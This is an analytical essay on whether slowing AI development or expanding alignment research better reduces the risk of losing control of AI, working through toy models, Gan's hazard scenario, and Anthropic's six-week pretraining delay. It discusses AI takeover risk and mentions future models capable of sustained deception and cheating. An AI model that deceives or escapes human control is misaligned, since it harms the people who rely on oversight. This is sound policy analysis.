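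### The pace of capability

The monthly requirement also depends on how fast capabilities improve, which is much easier to measure than the slope of the curve. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the testing organization METR, estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

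If each doubling of the horizon required one more halving of the hazard, researchers would have to achieve a halving every 3.6 months. In Gan's scenario, one halving takes about 8 months with the usual 5 percent of computing power and 2.9 months with all of it. If a doubling required only a third of a halving, researchers would have almost 11 months for each halving, and the usual 5 percent would be enough. So even if the pace of doubling were known precisely, the result would still depend on the slope (how many halvings each doubling requires), which is unknown.

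The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

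Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty, depending on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A requirement curve plotted against doublings of the horizon could appear to bend upward around 30 minutes just because each later doubling represents a bigger gain in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling, so this matters mostly for comparisons with older models.

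The pace also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed one. If the most dangerous abilities are improving more slowly than programming, software time horizons overstate how fast the requirement is growing.

Progress inside a leading developer may be faster than its public models suggest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. In the toy example, research supplies 20 units a year, which only just meets the requirement at C = 10. Multiplying the pace by 1.3 would raise the yearly requirement to 26 units, and multiplying it by 3 would raise it to 60. Outsiders can't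 check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### How far the data fix the shape

The 2026 incidents show that existing methods do not keep current systems safe in every setting, but they don't show whether the remaining work is growing, shrinking or simply not done yet. Good behavior from current models doesn't show this either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Those two views are consistent because the early part of a convex curve can look almost straight.

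The uncertainty has large consequences later on. At C = 20 in the toy example, the requirement is 310 units of safety knowledge on the straight line through the first two points and 400 on the curve. If researchers have accumulated 300 by then, they are 10 units short if the line is right and 100 short if the curve is right.

Current data aren't enough to tell which of those forecasts is right. They support a fairly good estimate of the pace of progress on software tasks and provide some evidence that the requirement rises with capability, but almost none on whether that rise is convex. A case for slowing down is therefore better supported if it depends on pace than if it depends on convexity, though it still needs an estimate of the slope. Until developers publish the resources needed to bring each generation up to the same standard, anyone using the argument should work out whether it justifies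 slowing down for both a linear and a convex requirement.

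## Working out what an extra unit of alignment research buys

The argument for slowing AI rests on the assumption that an extra unit of research achieves less when the requirement curve bends upward. That depends on how a shortfall in safety knowledge turns into danger. If any shortfall is fatal, the assumption is correct. If the danger builds up gradually, a steeper curve can make extra research more valuable. Unless credited to a source, the payoff figures below are original calculations based on the toy example and published formulas.

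### If any shortfall is fatal

Suppose a system is safe if the stock of knowledge meets the requirement and causes a catastrophe otherwise. An extra unit of knowledge then raises the highest safe capability by 1 divided by the slope of the requirement curve.

| Capability | Gain if R = 10C | Gain if R = C² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

On the convex curve, the gain halves between C = 10 and C = 20, so the assumption holds. It also holds when the gain is measured in time. With capability rising by 1 a year, an extra unit of knowledge lets developers continue safely for another 18 days at C = 10 and another 9 days at C = 20. On the straight line, the extra time is always about five weeks. These times don't depend on the scale used for capability.

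Raising the safe limit helps only if developers stay within it. In year 10 of the toy example, the convex requirement is 400 units and the stock is 300. One more unit raises the safe limit from 17.32 to 17.35, which doesn't help a developer already running a system at C = 20. That developer gets no benefit until all 100 missing units are added.

### If risk follows an S-shaped curve

A less extreme assumption is that risk follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. It is low when knowledge far exceeds the requirement, 50 percent when the two are equal and close to 100 percent when the shortfall is large. The formula is

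risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−shortfall/w))

where w sets how gradual the change is. A small extra amount of knowledge lowers the risk by risk × (1 − risk) ÷ w per unit. This is largest when the risk is 50 percent and shrinks toward zero on both sides.

The table applies the formula to the toy example with w set at 10 units. The payoff is how many percentage points the risk falls for each extra unit of knowledge.

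| Year | Gap if R = 10C | Payoff | Gap if R = C² | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.5 | None | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 surplus | 1.0 | 4 short | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 surplus | 0.07 | 25 short | 0.7 |
| 10 | 100 surplus | 0.0005 | 100 short | 0.0005 |

In year 5, an extra unit of research reduces risk about ten times as much on the convex curve as on the straight line, where little risk remains. By year 10, it reduces risk by the same tiny amount on both, because success is almost certain on the line and almost impossible on the curve.

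A smaller stock can reverse the comparison. If researchers had accumulated only 200 units by year 10, they would exactly meet the straight-line requirement, and an extra unit would cut the risk by 2.5 points. On the convex curve they would be 200 units short, and an extra unit would barely reduce the risk.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this kind of curve to explain why some projects are beyond help. Its example is a company that builds trading drones and doesn't take security seriously. Good advice might improve the company's odds fivefold, from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, but its chance of success would still round to zero. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent, but would add less than one point to a 99 percent chance.

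The dialogue contains no data supporting the S-shape. But if the shape is right, two people can agree on how much a new alignment method improves the odds and still disagree about whether it is worth funding, because one of them thinks failure is nearly certain even with it.

### If knowledge reduces every later hazard

In Gan's model there is no threshold. Safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by the same proportion, and the payoff follows in three steps.

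1. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard.
2. A small addition to knowledge, available from the start, lowers H by H times the amount added.
3. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by H × e^(−H) per unit of knowledge.

| Cumulative hazard (H) | Probability of catastrophe | Fall in probability per unit of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |
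| 0.29 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 1.39 | 75% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.07 |

These rates apply to small additions, whereas a whole unit of knowledge is enough to cut the hazard by 63 percent. According to Gan, a month of research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. An extra month's worth of knowledge, available from the start, would lower a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 72 percent, and a 25 percent probability to about 23 percent.

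The payoff peaks at H = 1, because there is less hazard to remove when H is lower, and so much remains when H is higher that a catastrophe will probably happen anyway.

A steeper requirement curve increases the shortfall, which increases H. This raises the payoff of research until the probability of catastrophe reaches 63 percent, and lowers it after that. For example, if a steeper curve doubles H, the payoff rises from 0.22 to 0.32 when the probability starts at 25 percent, but falls from 0.35 to 0.17 when it starts at 75 percent.

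This is a problem for the argument because many estimates of the risk are well below 63 percent. The 75 percent in Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 25 percent forecast for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable. But anyone who accepts this model and one of the lower figures should conclude that a somewhat steeper curve makes extra research more valuable.

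In Gan's simulations, the reduction in risk also depends on the starting risk. One policy moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, so customers receive 11.5 percent less in services over the 18 months than they otherwise would have. Gan finds that it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second.

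These payoffs are on the high side because they assume that the knowledge is available from the start and that methods keep working on stronger models. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, so knowledge that arrives just before then still has a payoff of 0.26, compared with 0.35 if it is available from the start. A method that stopped working halfway up the capability scale would protect against only the first quarter of the hazard, and its payoff would drop to 0.09.

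### What a unit of knowledge costs

Funders pay for researchers and computing power, but the knowledge they get in return can shrink for reasons unrelated to the requirement curve. In Gan's scenario, half the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from studying the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power.

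| Safety share | Learning speed | Gain per extra percentage point of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.041 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.029 |

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and the next doubling adds less per percentage point of computing power. This would be true even if the requirement were flat, so if safety spending seems to achieve less and less, that isn't evidence that the requirement is bending upward.

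Returns can also diminish as a field matures. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on research fields, considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems early, so each doubling of the total work brings roughly the same benefit, a pattern called logarithmic returns. If alignment research works this way and effort stays constant, the eleventh year adds only about a seventh as much as the second.

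One of Cotton-Barratt's simulations has 100 equally useful problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of work, the return on an extra unit is about a quarter of what it was after 200 units. If returns were exactly logarithmic, it would be a fifth. The logarithmic approximation is less reliable near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

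Returns could be worse than logarithmic if a few lines of research are far more promising than the rest and researchers can recognize them early. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes this possibility, but adds that the conclusion is largely built into the model's assumptions.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The calculations so far treat the size of the requirement as known, but the plausible range is very wide. evhub thinks that if developers only have to train away problems they can detect, alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine. But evhub also thinks it could very possibly be as hard as the Apollo program, and sees little evidence against that.

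In another essay, which deals with problems like this, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem stays unsolved until the total work reaches some amount that people can't guess even to within a factor of ten. A reasonable starting point is then that each doubling of the work is equally likely to bring the solution. If the lowest plausible amount is x and the highest is y, the chance of success by the time the work reaches z is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

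Suppose alignment takes somewhere between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of total research within that range has about a 15 percent chance of bringing the solution. Estimated before any work begins, one more researcher-year adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success after the first 100 researcher-years, and 0.02 points after the first 1,000. If researchers reach 1,000 without success, the chance from one more year rises to 0.04 points, because they have ruled out the possibility that alignment takes 1,000 or fewer.

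Uncertainty also weakens the effect of a steeper requirement. Suppose the problem could take up to 100,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000. After 1,000 researcher-years of unsuccessful work, the chance that one more will solve it only halves, from 0.04% to 0.02%. Cotton-Barratt concludes that misjudging the upper limit will rarely change the value of research by more than about a factor of ten. This no longer holds if the lower limit rises too. If people knew that alignment would take at least 5,000 researcher-years, the next year of work after 1,000 would have no chance of completing it, though it would still bring the solution closer.

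A single best guess about difficulty can make extra research look far more valuable than it is. Suppose 900 researcher-years of work will be done before a dangerous system arrives, and the best guess is that alignment takes 1,000. Going by that guess, a new program that adds 200 years seems certain to make the difference. But if the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the program raises the chance of success by only about 4 percentage points. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes this argument about problems in general and says that appeals to work on AI alignment can fit the pattern. Its author still thinks such work can be worthwhile, since a small chance of solving a huge problem may justify the effort.

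Having little time can make each unit of research more valuable. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) pointed out that if a solution is needed early, less work will have been done by then, so if returns diminish, an extra unit adds more. In the example above, if the dangerous system arrived after 500 researcher-years instead of 2,000, an extra researcher-year would be four times as likely to produce the solution in time. So a short deadline is not in itself a reason to give up on extra research.

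### When developers respond by going faster

All these payoffs assume that developers don't change their plans when safety improves. They might instead decide that it is now safe enough to build stronger systems sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) gives the example of a 1975 study by Peltzman, which concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in other areas found little or no such effect.

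The essay includes a simple model of a single developer, in which the chance of survival is e^(−capability ÷ safety) and capability is measured by its value to the developer. The developer chooses the capability that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by (capability + k), where k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is a capability of safety minus k, or zero if that is negative.

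The table uses k = 1. The last column adds a limit on how much capability the developer can use, set at 3.

| Safety | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

Safety research backfires without the limit, because the developer then builds systems it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If the limit applies, survival first becomes less likely and then more likely as research increases. Similarly, almost nobody would fly if planes were as dangerous as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

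The model depends on the developer holding back for safety. A developer already going as fast as it can has no restraint to give up, so better safety lowers the risk. In 2024, trammell thought there was little restraint in AI but that this could well change.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. If better safeguards can make a pause unnecessary, some of the benefit of safety research will be faster progress instead of lower risk. Neither article shows how large that share is.

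The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate how much extra safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe when three laboratories compete. Each laboratory chooses its speed by weighing the gains from arriving earlier against its own share of the added hazard. If all three have to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they also had to keep to their original speed, it would fall to about 46 percent, according to the model's formulas. The laboratories therefore cancel roughly a quarter of the benefit by speeding up. The extra research is still well worth doing in this scenario, but it would reduce the risk more if speed were limited.

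Some safety work, such as testing, can give a developer a reason to slow down by showing that a system is more dangerous than the developer believed.

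## Working out what a month of delay buys

A developer can close a shortfall in safety knowledge by learning faster or by advancing capability more slowly. If research and capability both advance at steady rates, whether there is enough safety knowledge at a given capability depends only on the ratio of those rates. A convex requirement is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer slowing capability over speeding up research. The better reason is that developers can slow capability by a much larger factor than they can speed up research.

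### Trading research against pace

In the toy example, capability rises by 1 unit a year while research adds 20 units of knowledge, so developers gain 20 units of knowledge for each unit of capability. Either doubling research or halving the pace of capability growth raises that figure to 40.

| Capability | Required if R = C² | Stock on the original plan | Stock if research doubles or pace halves |
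|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| 30 | 900 | 500 | 900 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 700 | 1,300 |

Either change alone gives a supply of 40 per unit of capability, which keeps the stock sufficient until C = 30. Making both changes gives 80, which keeps it sufficient until C = 70. This is because the requirement grows by C² − 100 as capability rises from 10 to C, an average of C + 10 per unit, and the stock is sufficient as long as research supplies at least that average.

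Developers who double their research reach C = 30 in year 20, while those who halve their pace reach it in year 40. Halving the pace therefore postpones AI's benefits by two decades and exposes people to each model for twice as long. If both were equally easy, doubling research would be the better choice.

In Gan's scenario, doubling the rate of safety research takes a lot of computing power. If a developer keeps half its computing power for capability research and moves the rest from serving customers to safety research, Gan's formula implies that it learns 2.08 times as fast as usual. Using the other half for safety too raises this to the maximum of 2.74, but leaves nothing for capability research. In the toy example, learning 2.08 times as fast keeps the stock sufficient until about C = 32. The benefit of slowing down has no such maximum. At a tenth of the original pace, the stock lasts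 until C = 190, and at zero the requirement stops rising.

Slowing down also frees computing power. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, so a developer can halve that speed by cutting the research from 50 percent of its chips to 12.5 percent. If the developer gives the freed chips to safety research, it learns almost twice as fast, and knowledge per unit of capability rises nearly fourfold. In the toy example, that is enough until about C = 68. If the developer uses the freed chips to serve customers instead, knowledge per unit of capability only doubles.

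### How Gan's scenario works

The toy example has no measure of danger, so it can't show how much risk a month of delay removes. Gan's 18-month scenario can show this for one catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control. It scores capability from 0 for the first model to 1 for the last, and it rests on four main assumptions.

1. Computing power doubles every six months.
2. Capability research speeds up as computing power grows and as models become better at research. With the same computing power, the final model makes this research ten times as fast as the first one does.
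3. Knowledge gained on early models protects later ones in full.
4. At full speed, half the hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard.

Research speed rises 28-fold over the 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and 3 months to cover the second. Gan counts no hazard after the final model arrives, assuming that an AI of that level, if still under control, could help align its successors.

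Two judgments by the AI Futures Project set the scale of the risk. It puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. It puts the probability at about 40 percent, or 0.511, if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that second case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power and total computing power standing still. This fixes how productive safety research must be:

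1. The first model is fairly safe, so waiting a year with it adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard.
2. That leaves 0.493 for the 18 months after the pause, which is 35.6 percent of the original 1.386.
3. Twelve months of research must therefore remove 64.4 percent of the later hazard. This works out at 8.3 percent a month, or a learning rate of 0.0861 in Gan's units.

The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, so the model can't confirm it. If the same safety regime had taken two years to produce that fall, the learning rate would be roughly half as high.

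### The value of a month

A month's pause has one benefit and one cost. Researchers learn something that reduces all the hazard still to come, but people spend another month exposed to the current model. Gan's formula for the value of a month is

value = (learning rate × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

A developer that stands still creates no step hazard, so its only hazard is the current model's state hazard. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. The rest of this table follows from the same equations.

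| Month | Hazard still ahead | Benefit of a month's learning | Hazard of standing still | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a one-month pause becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. These values are amounts of cumulative hazard. In terms of probability, a one-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

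A pause breaks even when the learning rate equals the hazard of standing still divided by the hazard still ahead. That break-even rate is about 0.002 at the start, 0.014 at month 12 and 0.049 at month 15, compared with the fitted rate of 0.0861. An early pause would therefore be justified even if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes. At month 15, given the hazards in the table, research would have to be at least about 57% as productive as assumed to justify a pause.

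The value of a month's delay also depends on how the developer uses the computing power it frees. If all of it goes to safety research, researchers learn at 2.16 times the usual speed. A month of delay at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If the developer instead uses all of it to serve customers, researchers still learn from the models in use, but at half the usual speed. A month of delay at the start is then worth only about 0.057, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 14.8.

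The formula assumes that a developer resumes where it stopped and advances at the same pace as before. Computing power that accumulates during a pause would break that assumption. A later month of delay could also be worth more than the first if researchers learned much more from stronger models, or if early knowledge lost its value as capability rose.

### How the gain changes with the length of the pause

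Each month of research removes a fraction of the hazard that remains, so later months of a pause achieve less than earlier ones. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause is worth 7.48 times the initial monthly value. That value is 0.117, so the pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.875.

This table gives the probability of catastrophe after pauses of different lengths, all at the start of the scenario.

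| Length of pause | Safety keeps its usual share | Capability computing power moves to safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 68% |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% |
| 6 months | 57% | 37% |
| 12 months | 40% | 15% |

Moving computing power to safety work during a pause makes a large difference. A six-month pause with this move reduces the risk slightly more than a twelve-month pause without it.

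The table can also be used to convert extra safety research into an equivalent delay. In this scenario, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent by taking it from customers, without changing the pace, lowers the risk from 75 to about 46 percent. A developer that left safety at its usual share would need to pause for just under 10 months to get the same result. If it moved its capability computing power to safety during the pause, it would need about four and a half months.

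Many people think the risk at full speed is well below 75 percent. Gan reruns the scenario at lower levels, assuming that a pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. A 12-month pause then cuts a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent. These are falls of about 15 and 6 percentage points, compared with 35 in the original case. Someone who starts from a 10 percent risk therefore has a much smaller benefit to weigh against the downsides of a year's delay.

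The learning rate matters at least as much as the starting risk. The next table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent and varies how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| Zero | 76% |

The pause only adds risk if research achieves nothing and computing power doesn't grow in that time. A wasted year at the start would raise the risk by less than one percentage point, while a wasted year at month 15 would raise it from 75 to about 87 percent.

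### What a steeper curve changes

A steeper requirement curve could make a month of delay more valuable by shifting more of the hazard toward the end, or by increasing the total hazard. In this scenario the timing hardly matters, even though the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold between the first model and the last. If the same total were spread evenly over the capability range, the first month would be worth 0.111 instead of 0.117, and pausing would stop being worthwhile about a month earlier.

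The total matters much more, but its effect can go either way. Suppose a steeper curve doubles every hazard.

| Risk at full speed | Fall in risk per month of pause, at the start | Risk if every hazard doubles | Fall in risk per month of pause, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 points | 44% | 2.7 points |
| 75% | 2.9 points | 94% | 1.5 points |

A steeper curve raises the value of a month of delay for someone who begins at 25 percent and lowers it for someone who begins at 75 percent, as it does with extra research. The patterns match because, in Gan's formula, a pause reduces risk only by giving researchers time to learn, so whatever changes the value of their knowledge also changes the value of the time. Under that formula, the claim that a steep curve makes research less useful and time more useful is false.

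The claim is more plausible for a lasting limit on capability, because such a limit avoids more of the requirement when the requirement is convex than when it is linear. But a developer that stops for good still faces the hazard from the model it already has. If Gan's developer stopped permanently at month 15, it would avoid the remaining 1.05 of cumulative hazard but accumulate about 0.60 over the following years, even with safety research continuing at its usual rate. Stopping permanently at the start would add only 0.03.

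### Counting the other dangers of waiting

Gan's model includes only the danger from AI. During a delay, people also die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and they remain exposed to wars and pandemics it might have helped prevent.

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarizes, weighs these background dangers against the risk of a single launch of superintelligence. People should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the background danger takes away. Suppose the launch risk is x and falls at a rate r, and the background danger is m a year. The two effects balance when

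x = m ÷ (m + r)

For example, suppose the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, and AI would remove a 0.1 percent annual chance of human extinction from other causes. The best time to launch is then when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If that annual chance were 1 percent, the best time would come earlier, when the launch risk was still about 9 percent.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people who already exist. The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon might become available later, but the disease could kill the patient first. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch now or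 never, and x is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

When people can choose the launch date, the best wait depends on how fast safety improves. The table applies Binder's rule to a launch whose risk starts at 50 percent, with a background danger of 2.5 percent a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

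| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Already acceptable | None |
| 5% | 33% | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.1 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.8 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7 years |

Launching soon is better when safety progress is very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are best when progress is in between, as in Bostrom's fuller model. The exception in Bostrom's model is that never launching is best if the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves.

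These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who worries only about human extinction, and puts the background risk at 0.1 percent a year, would use a much smaller m. If launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be about 38 years instead of 9. The results also depend on how people value their own futures. A preference for benefits that arrive sooner usually lengthens the best wait, because the extra centuries count for less. A large improvement in the quality of life after the launch shortens it, though only up to a point.

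The early months of delay in Gan's scenario are easy to justify, even counting only existing people. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 5 million a month, which is about 0.06 percent of the world's population. Even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved all of them, a month's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of everyone dying by more than 0.06 percentage points. The first month of a pause lowers the risk by about 3 points if it starts at 75 percent, and by about 0.8 points if it starts at 10 percent. Losing control of AI might not kill everyone, which would reduce the benefit, but the margin is large. That margin assumes safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month, or 64 percent over a year, which is toward the fast end of the range in the table.

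### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provides a real example. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident prompted it. Anthropic is delaying mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

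The delay was not a full pause in AI development, which Amodei still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect, citing the AI Futures Project's model, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

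The two accounts may measure different things. Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late while the dangerous systems that follow arrive almost on time, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The risk in Gan's scenario depends mostly on those later systems, so the estimate of two to three days is more relevant.

The table uses Gan's formula to show how much difference this makes. It assumes that the delay comes at the start of the 18 months and applies to every leading developer. Anthropic acted alone, so the figures overstate the effect of its delay.

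| What developers do | Risk, starting from 75% |
|---|---|
| Halt capability research for six weeks and move its computing power to safety | 66% |
| Halt it for six weeks and leave safety at its usual share | 71% |
| Halt it for six weeks and use all computing power for customers | 73% |
| Postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days | 74.5% |

The last row uses the faster learning rate from the first row. At the usual rate, two to three days would lower the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A true six-week halt with the computing power moved to safety work would lower it by about 9 points, or about 5 points if the starting risk were 25 percent.

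Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company's public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. The formula also leaves out one of the delay's main purposes, which is to improve security so that a powerful model is harder to steal, because Gan's definition of catastrophe covers only a loss of control.

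Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By Gan's formula, cutting the risk from 75 percent to 5 percent would take a pause of almost four years if safety research kept its usual share of computing power, or about 19 months if the computing power used for capabilities were moved to safety. Both figures assume that researchers could keep learning from the same early model at the same rate throughout the pause. If they began to run out of useful things to study, the pause would have to be longer.

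Anthropic's reassignment of staff may matter more than its delay. It moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work and from running its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Slashdot. Anthropic hasn't said how much it expects this to speed up its learning. If every leading developer made a similar change and safety learning sped up by a quarter for six weeks, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall by about one percentage point, roughly twice the effect of postponing dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If they kept up that faster rate for all 18 months, with no delay, the risk would fall from 75 to about 63 percent.

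## Deciding whether safety work needs stronger models first

The figures for a month of delay are based on the assumption that researchers learn as much from the first model in Gan's scenario as from the last. Many opponents of a pause disagree, arguing that useful safety research needs capable models, so pausing model development would also stop developers from learning how to make models safe.

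Stronger models could help safety research in two ways. Researchers can study failures, such as sustained deception, that appear only in models capable of them. They can also use the models to write code, run experiments and look for flaws. If both benefits are large, a month of research achieves much less this year than it would next year, so an early pause uses up the available delay when research is least productive.

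### The objection in 2023 and in 2026

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, objected that a pause would limit the feedback alignment researchers need. On this argument, nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers have to see a failure, correct it and check the result. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose thought there was little left to learn from GPT-4, which already seemed about as well aligned as it could be. On this view, tricking a model into harmful answers exposes a lack of robustness rather than misalignment. Belrose also considered alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", so a rule against capability research would tend to block alignment research too.

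Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. So they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. According to Belrose, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leader in that theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Most researchers also came to see Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", which began in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become entrenched because nobody could test them.

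This record supports a narrower conclusion than Belrose drew from it. Researchers had no capable model before 2020, but during a pause they would keep the ones they had. The record suggests that having a capable model helps a great deal, but it provides little evidence of how much a somewhat better one would add.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Belrose about 2023 but reaches the opposite conclusion about the present. Amodei asks what anyone would have done with the extra time under earlier proposals. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels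 of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

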